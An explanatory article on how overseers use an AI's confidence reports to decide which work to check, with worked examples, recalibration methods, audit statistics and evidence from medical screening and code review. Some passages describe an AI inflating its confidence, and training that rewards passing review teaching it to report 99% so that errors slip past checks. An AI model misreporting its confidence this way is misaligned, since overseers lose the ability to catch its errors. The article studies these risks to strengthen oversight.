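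This argument is stronger for deliberate misconduct than for ordinary mistakes. A coding agent that wrongly expects its work to succeed has no misconduct to admit, so training it to confess would not necessarily correct its overconfidence.

Researchers usually have nothing to check a model's reports about its internal states against, so experiments on introspection, the ability to make such reports, create the state to be reported. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, planted a known concept in a model's internal activity, asked the model whether it detected anything, and compared the reply with what he had planted. Kaddour and colleagues cite his work as evidence of a limited but functional awareness of internal states. But a planted concept is simpler than a goal acquired in training, so a model that can name the concept may not be able to describe the goal.

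### What developers ask of their models

Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Claude should be calibrated, acknowledging when it is uncertain or lacks knowledge and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.6's underconfidence is also a fault, even if it does less harm than overconfidence in many settings.

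Kalai and colleagues summarise the guidance in OpenAI's Model Spec as a ranking in which a correct answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. They call this vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. If a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, a penalty of one ninth of a point for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 10%, while a penalty of nine points raises the threshold to 90%. Both penalties fit the ranking. The right penalty depends on the question, since making up the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than making up how many people a lift can carry.

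## What happens when an overseer relies on self-reports, and how to check them

An overseer responsible for more work than she can check has to choose which tasks to check. A common rule is to check every task for which the AI reports confidence below some threshold and accept the rest. Under this rule, no person sees the work above the threshold, so an error can go unnoticed if the AI overstates its confidence.

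The right threshold depends on what a missed error costs. If p is the chance that a task is right, c is the cost of a check and L is the cost of missing an error, a check is worthwhile when (1 − p) × L is greater than c. The overseer should therefore check whenever:

p < 1 − c/L

A threshold of 90% makes sense if missing an error costs ten times as much as a check.

### One threshold and three kinds of report

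Suppose an AI completes 1,000 tasks and gets 100 of them wrong. The overseer checks every task on which the AI reports less than 90% confidence, and a check always reveals any error.

If the reports are calibrated, the AI might report 98% confidence on 700 tasks, of which 14 are wrong, and about 71% on the other 300, of which 86 are wrong. The overseer checks those 300 and catches 86 of the 100 errors.

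Suppose the AI inflates its reports but keeps them in the same order, so that 98% becomes 99% and 71% becomes 95%. Every report is then above the threshold, so the overseer checks nothing and misses all 100 errors.

Finally, suppose the AI again reports 98% on 700 tasks and 71% on 300, but its reports are unrelated to which tasks it gets right. It gets about 10% of the tasks wrong at either level, so her 300 checks catch about 30 errors, as many as if she had picked the tasks at random.

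| Reports | Checks | Errors caught | Errors passed | Total cost (check = 1, missed error = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 300 | 86 | 14 | 440 |
| Inflated | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Uninformative | 300 | 30 | 70 | 1,000 |

Checking all 1,000 tasks would also cost 1,000, so neither the inflated nor the uninformative reports save the overseer anything. But the inflated reports are easy to correct for, because the AI still reports less confidence on the tasks it is more likely to have got wrong. If she knew about the inflation, she could raise the threshold to 97% and catch the same 86 errors, though no threshold would help with the uninformative reports.

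The calibrated reports in this example have an AUC of 0.81, much better than the 0.51 to 0.64 Kaddour and colleagues found for coding agents. If an AI with an AUC in that range also used two levels of confidence and put 300 of the 1,000 tasks below the threshold, checking those 300 would catch only 32 to 55 errors.

### Correcting the reports

A developer with a record of an AI's past confidence reports and whether its answers were right can convert each new report into a more accurate figure. This is called recalibration, and two common methods are temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

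Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks in 2017, corrects every report with a single number, T. Developers usually apply it to a model's internal scores, but it also works on stated percentages. The developer converts each probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by T, and converts the result back into a probability. A T above 1 moves reports towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%. The developer chooses the T whose corrected probabilities make the past results most likely.

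For the inflated reports, the best T is about 1.66, which turns 99% into 94% and 95% into 86%. Both figures are still wrong, since the true success rates are 98% and 71%. But 94% is above the threshold and 86% is now below it, so the overseer checks the right 300 tasks and catches 86 errors.

Isotonic regression corrects reported confidence without a formula. It replaces each reported level with the share of past tasks at that level that the AI got right, merging levels where necessary so that a higher report never gets a lower corrected figure. If the AI got 80% of the tasks it reported at 91% right, and 70% of an equal number it reported at 93%, the method gives both levels 75%. In the earlier example, it turns 99% back into 98% and 95% back into 71%.

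This flexibility requires more data. With only 20 past tasks at a confidence level where the true success rate is 71%, the corrected figure would typically be off by about ten percentage points. Temperature scaling estimates only one number from the whole record, so it is safer when the record is short.

Neither method can make uninformative reports informative. Isotonic regression would change both 98% and 71% to 90%. The corrected reports would be perfectly calibrated, but they would give the overseer no reason to check one task before another. Temperature scaling would change 98% to about 93% and 71% to about 64%, so she would still check the same 300 tasks and find the same 30 errors. She needs another source of information, such as automated tests of the work. Meyer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about language models in general. They recommend using stated confidence to trigger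 outside checks, but not as evidence that an answer is true.

### Why a correction can stop working

Both methods depend on new tasks resembling the old ones. Suppose the overseer has corrected the inflated reports, and the AI then starts on an unfamiliar kind of work. When it reports 99% confidence, it is now wrong 12% of the time instead of 2%, but the correction still turns 99% into 98%. Of every 700 tasks she accepts, 84 are wrong instead of 14, and she can't tell this from the reports. Updating the model can also make the correction inaccurate, and so can rewording the request for its confidence, which changed the reports in Meyer and colleagues' test.

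A correction can also fail because of how developers train the AI. Suppose the AI earns a reward whenever its work passes review. After the correction, tasks reported at 99% pass unchecked, while those reported at 95% go to a reviewer who catches the errors. Training will reinforce reports of 99%, whether or not the AI has anything like an intention to deceive. If it eventually reports 99% on every task, all 100 errors pass with a corrected confidence of 98%. A second correction would lower the figure to 90% for every task, but the overseer still couldn't use the reports to tell strong work from weak, because they would all be the same.

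Developers can avoid this by rewarding accurate confidence, for example with a reward based on the Brier score. But to calculate that reward, they need to know which tasks the AI got right. If they count accepted work as correct, a report of 99% confidence will seem accurate whenever it leads the overseer to accept the work without checking. So they need to judge correctness with checks that the AI's reports can't prevent.

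### Auditing accepted work

The tasks that an overseer checks under the threshold rule can mislead her about the tasks she accepts without checking. With the uninformative reports, she would find that tasks reported at 71% were right 90% of the time. She might conclude that the AI was underconfident and lower the threshold, although the work she had accepted contained 70 errors, five times as many as the reports implied. With the inflated reports, she would check no tasks and so would have no results to learn from.

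To find out how many errors pass, she has to check a random sample of the work she would otherwise accept. Suppose she checks n such tasks and finds no errors. If the true error rate is e, the probability of that result is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the solution of:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 tasks, e is about 1%, so she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the "certain" tasks are wrong. A quick way to approximate e is 3/n.

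| Accepted tasks checked, with no errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calibrated AI reports 98% confidence on the tasks the overseer accepts, so she should expect about six errors in a sample of 300 even if its reports are accurate. A sample of 100 accepted tasks is enough to detect a serious problem. She should expect about two errors if the reports are calibrated and ten if they are inflated or uninformative. If she treats six or more errors as a warning, she will raise a false alarm about 1.5% of the time and detect either problem about 94% of the time.

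The same audit can show whether recalibration will help. With the inflated reports, most of the errors would be among the tasks reported at 95%. With the uninformative reports, errors would be about equally common at every level of reported confidence. The sampled tasks also provide the up-to-date results needed for a new correction.

Random audits are much less useful against rare disasters. The overseer would need to check about 30,000 random tasks and find no failures to show that fewer than one in 10,000 goes wrong. If a single failure could be catastrophic, she has to check every task of that kind, whatever confidence the AI reports.

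### When the auditor is wrong

An audit's accuracy depends on how well the checker recognises errors. If she finds only half of the errors in the tasks she examines, finding none in a sample of 300 shows that the error rate is below 2%, not 1%. She can also make an AI look worse than it is by counting correct work as wrong.

Meyer and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to check 100 factual claims about well-known people against Wikipedia. DeepSeek Flash had written the claims and given a confidence figure for each. Sonnet labelled 20 claims as contradicted, but when the researchers inspected those 20, they found that only five were. An audit that relied on Sonnet alone would have reported four times as many false claims as the researchers confirmed. The researchers didn't inspect the other 80 claims, so they may have missed some false ones. The five false claims had an average confidence of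 83%, but one had at least 90% and would have passed the overseer's threshold.

Human labels can be wrong too. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) compared two answer keys for an experiment in which 51 people judged medical images with an AI's help. Using an independent standard set by radiologists changed the correct answer for five images. This reclassified 101 decisions to agree with the AI from over-reliance to appropriate reliance, and 51 from appropriate reliance to over-reliance.

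### How radiologists use an AI's confidence

Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence on professionals who use an AI's confidence to divide their attention. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The radiologists could choose to read an examination with AI software, which scored how suspicious each examination was and tagged the least suspicious as "normal". Its thresholds came from earlier German screening data and were meant to tag about 60% of examinations, but in the study it tagged 56.7%.

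The radiologists still read the examinations tagged as normal, but spent an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 seconds on the others. In the group read with the software, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or about 13 per 100,000. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist used the software, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software also classed as normal, or about 23 per 100,000. This could mean the tag made radiologists less watchful. But the difference is borderline statistically significant, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software, so the groups may not be comparable.

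The software seems to have helped overall. After adjusting for those choices, the researchers estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it. Part of the gain came from an alert that appeared only after a radiologist had judged an examination harmless that the AI rated highly suspicious, so radiologists had to form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. They saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

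Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. However, the calculation leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. These appear later, so the researchers planned to look for them over two to three years. Some of the researchers were from Vara, the company that makes the software.

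The Swedish MASAI trial used a rule closer to the one in the example. The software sent high-risk examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group, and the AI-supported group required 44.2% less reading work.

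MASAI also used interval cancers to check the work that radiologists had accepted. These are cancers that cause symptoms after a normal screening result and before the next screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that their rate was 12% lower in the AI-supported group. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that fewer readings led to more missed cancers.

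The threshold rule had several advantages in these programmes. The AI's scores were good at separating healthy women from women with cancer, the developers of the German software had set its thresholds using known results, and at least one radiologist read every examination. Screening is also repetitive, so new cases resemble old ones. An agent that writes software or manages a project may have none of these advantages. Neither study tested what radiologists do when the software misstates its confidence.

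### Clinicians who see a confidence figure

A smaller experiment used the same 90% dividing line between high and low confidence as the example. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right 81% of the time. When its confidence was below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than when they saw no confidence figure. When its confidence was 90% or higher, trust, agreement and decision time did not change significantly. The analysis does not support the abstract's claim that high confidence substantially increased trust (p = 0.169).

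The clinicians therefore gave more attention to low-confidence cases, as the threshold rule requires. The confidence figures may not fully explain the extra attention, because images that get low confidence from an AI are often difficult for people too. The clinicians also always saw the images without confidence figures first, so practice could have affected the comparison.

The effect on accuracy is unclear. The researchers report that high confidence lowered it by 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020) and suggest over-reliance as the reason. They also report a larger drop of 8.7 points at low confidence, which was not significant (p = 0.675). For both results to be correct, the second estimate would have to be about thirty times less precise than the first, so at least one figure may be a misprint.

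A warning of high uncertainty doesn't guarantee that an expert will catch an AI's error. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), Wang, Duell and colleagues showed five medical experts an AI's classifications of blood cells, each with an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Half of the wrong classifications had high uncertainty and half had low uncertainty, so the combined figure doesn't show how much the warnings helped.

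Seeing the AI's answer first can make an overseer's check less effective. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If the overseer in the example caught only 45.5% of the errors in the tasks she checked, she would find 39 errors in her 300 checks on the calibrated AI instead of 86. She would avoid some of this influence by judging the work before seeing the AI's answer, as the German radiologists did with the alerts.

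*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* comes closest to testing how false probabilities affect medical professionals. Radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. They changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they had put in the correct diagnostic category. The estimate was both the AI's advice and its stated probability, so the effect of wrong confidence can't be separated from that of wrong advice.

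### Code reviewers

Software developers often review AI-written code without any confidence figure. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a design study with practitioners, found that reviewers could not give riskier parts of a change more attention because the agent did not indicate where it was unsure. They read every line instead, which is slow when an agent produces a lot of code.

Some developers use another AI to decide which code needs their attention. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of respondents who used AI for code review used it to choose which changes within a submission deserved most attention, and 13% used it to choose between submissions. Most (79%) used it to understand the code or guide their review.

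Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed code changes that reviewers must approve. If doubts remained after a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code.

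Rahman and colleagues cite studies of software projects in which many pull requests written by agents received no human review. They also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex.

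Reviewers' trust can also affect which errors they look for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, 12 participants (37.5%) judged code by different criteria when it was labeled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and more problems with style or consistency. A reviewer with too much trust could therefore spend as long as anyone else on the code and still miss a logical error.

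A confidence score for each line of code could direct reviewers to the lines most likely to be wrong. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) develops methods for producing such scores and cites an earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which suggests that highlighting helps programmers when the highlighted code does need repair. If the scores were wrong, the highlighting would draw reviewers away from the errors.

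No published experiment appears to have varied how well calibrated an AI's reports were while professionals chose which of its work to check. The experiments that deliberately misstated an AI's confidence asked people to name cities, solve puzzles or bet on answers to invented questions, not to do their own jobs. In research on operators, Boyce and colleagues also used students in place of soldiers. Professionals may know more about the task and get more feedback than these participants, but they also have more work to get through and may see the same AI succeed hundreds of times.

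### Why an overseer's trust is poor evidence

An overseer who judges an AI by the errors she finds can trust it most when she is missing the most errors. In the example, she finds 86 errors with the calibrated reports, 30 with the uninformative ones and none with the inflated ones. She will therefore trust the AI most when its reports are inflated, even though she misses all 100 errors.

Trust ratings can also miss large differences in reliability. *The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents* (2022) describes an experiment in which 25 students sat in a driving simulator with a robot that told them about hazards and when to take control. What the robot said was always accurate for about half of the students and 60% accurate for the rest. The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust ratings or in how often they obeyed the robot. Students with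 the unreliable robot reported more effort and noticed less of what was happening around them, so its errors had an effect that the trust questionnaire did not detect.

The students rated the robot as more intelligent when it volunteered its reasons than when they had to ask for them (4.04 versus 3.80 out of 5). This result is less certain because everyone used the more talkative version first. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of accuracy on trust.

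Professionals can also become more confident without getting better results. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians rated their trust in an AI at 5.18 out of 7 on average. They felt more confident in their diagnoses when they used it, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes changed their confidence but not their diagnosis after seeing an AI's output, and the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. They may have felt reassured without examining the image again.

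An overseer's confidence in her own checking is also a poor guide to how thoroughly she checked. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) asked scientists how they checked AI-written code and how confident they were in their evaluation of it. Their confidence was unrelated to the number of checking methods they reported (r = 0.05), but it tended to be higher among those with more confidence in the AI (r = 0.33).

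Even records of behaviour can mislead if they show only how often people agree with an AI. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely between the studies. An overseer who approves 95% of an AI's work may have checked it carefully or not at all.

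An organisation can test its overseers by planting known errors among the tasks they check. If the overseers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, they probably miss about 40% of the real ones too, provided the planted errors are equally hard to find. At that rate, 300 checks of the calibrated AI's work would catch about 52 errors instead of 86. A random audit of accepted tasks covers the errors that never reach a checker. Together, the two tests let the organisation estimate how many of the AI's errors get through.
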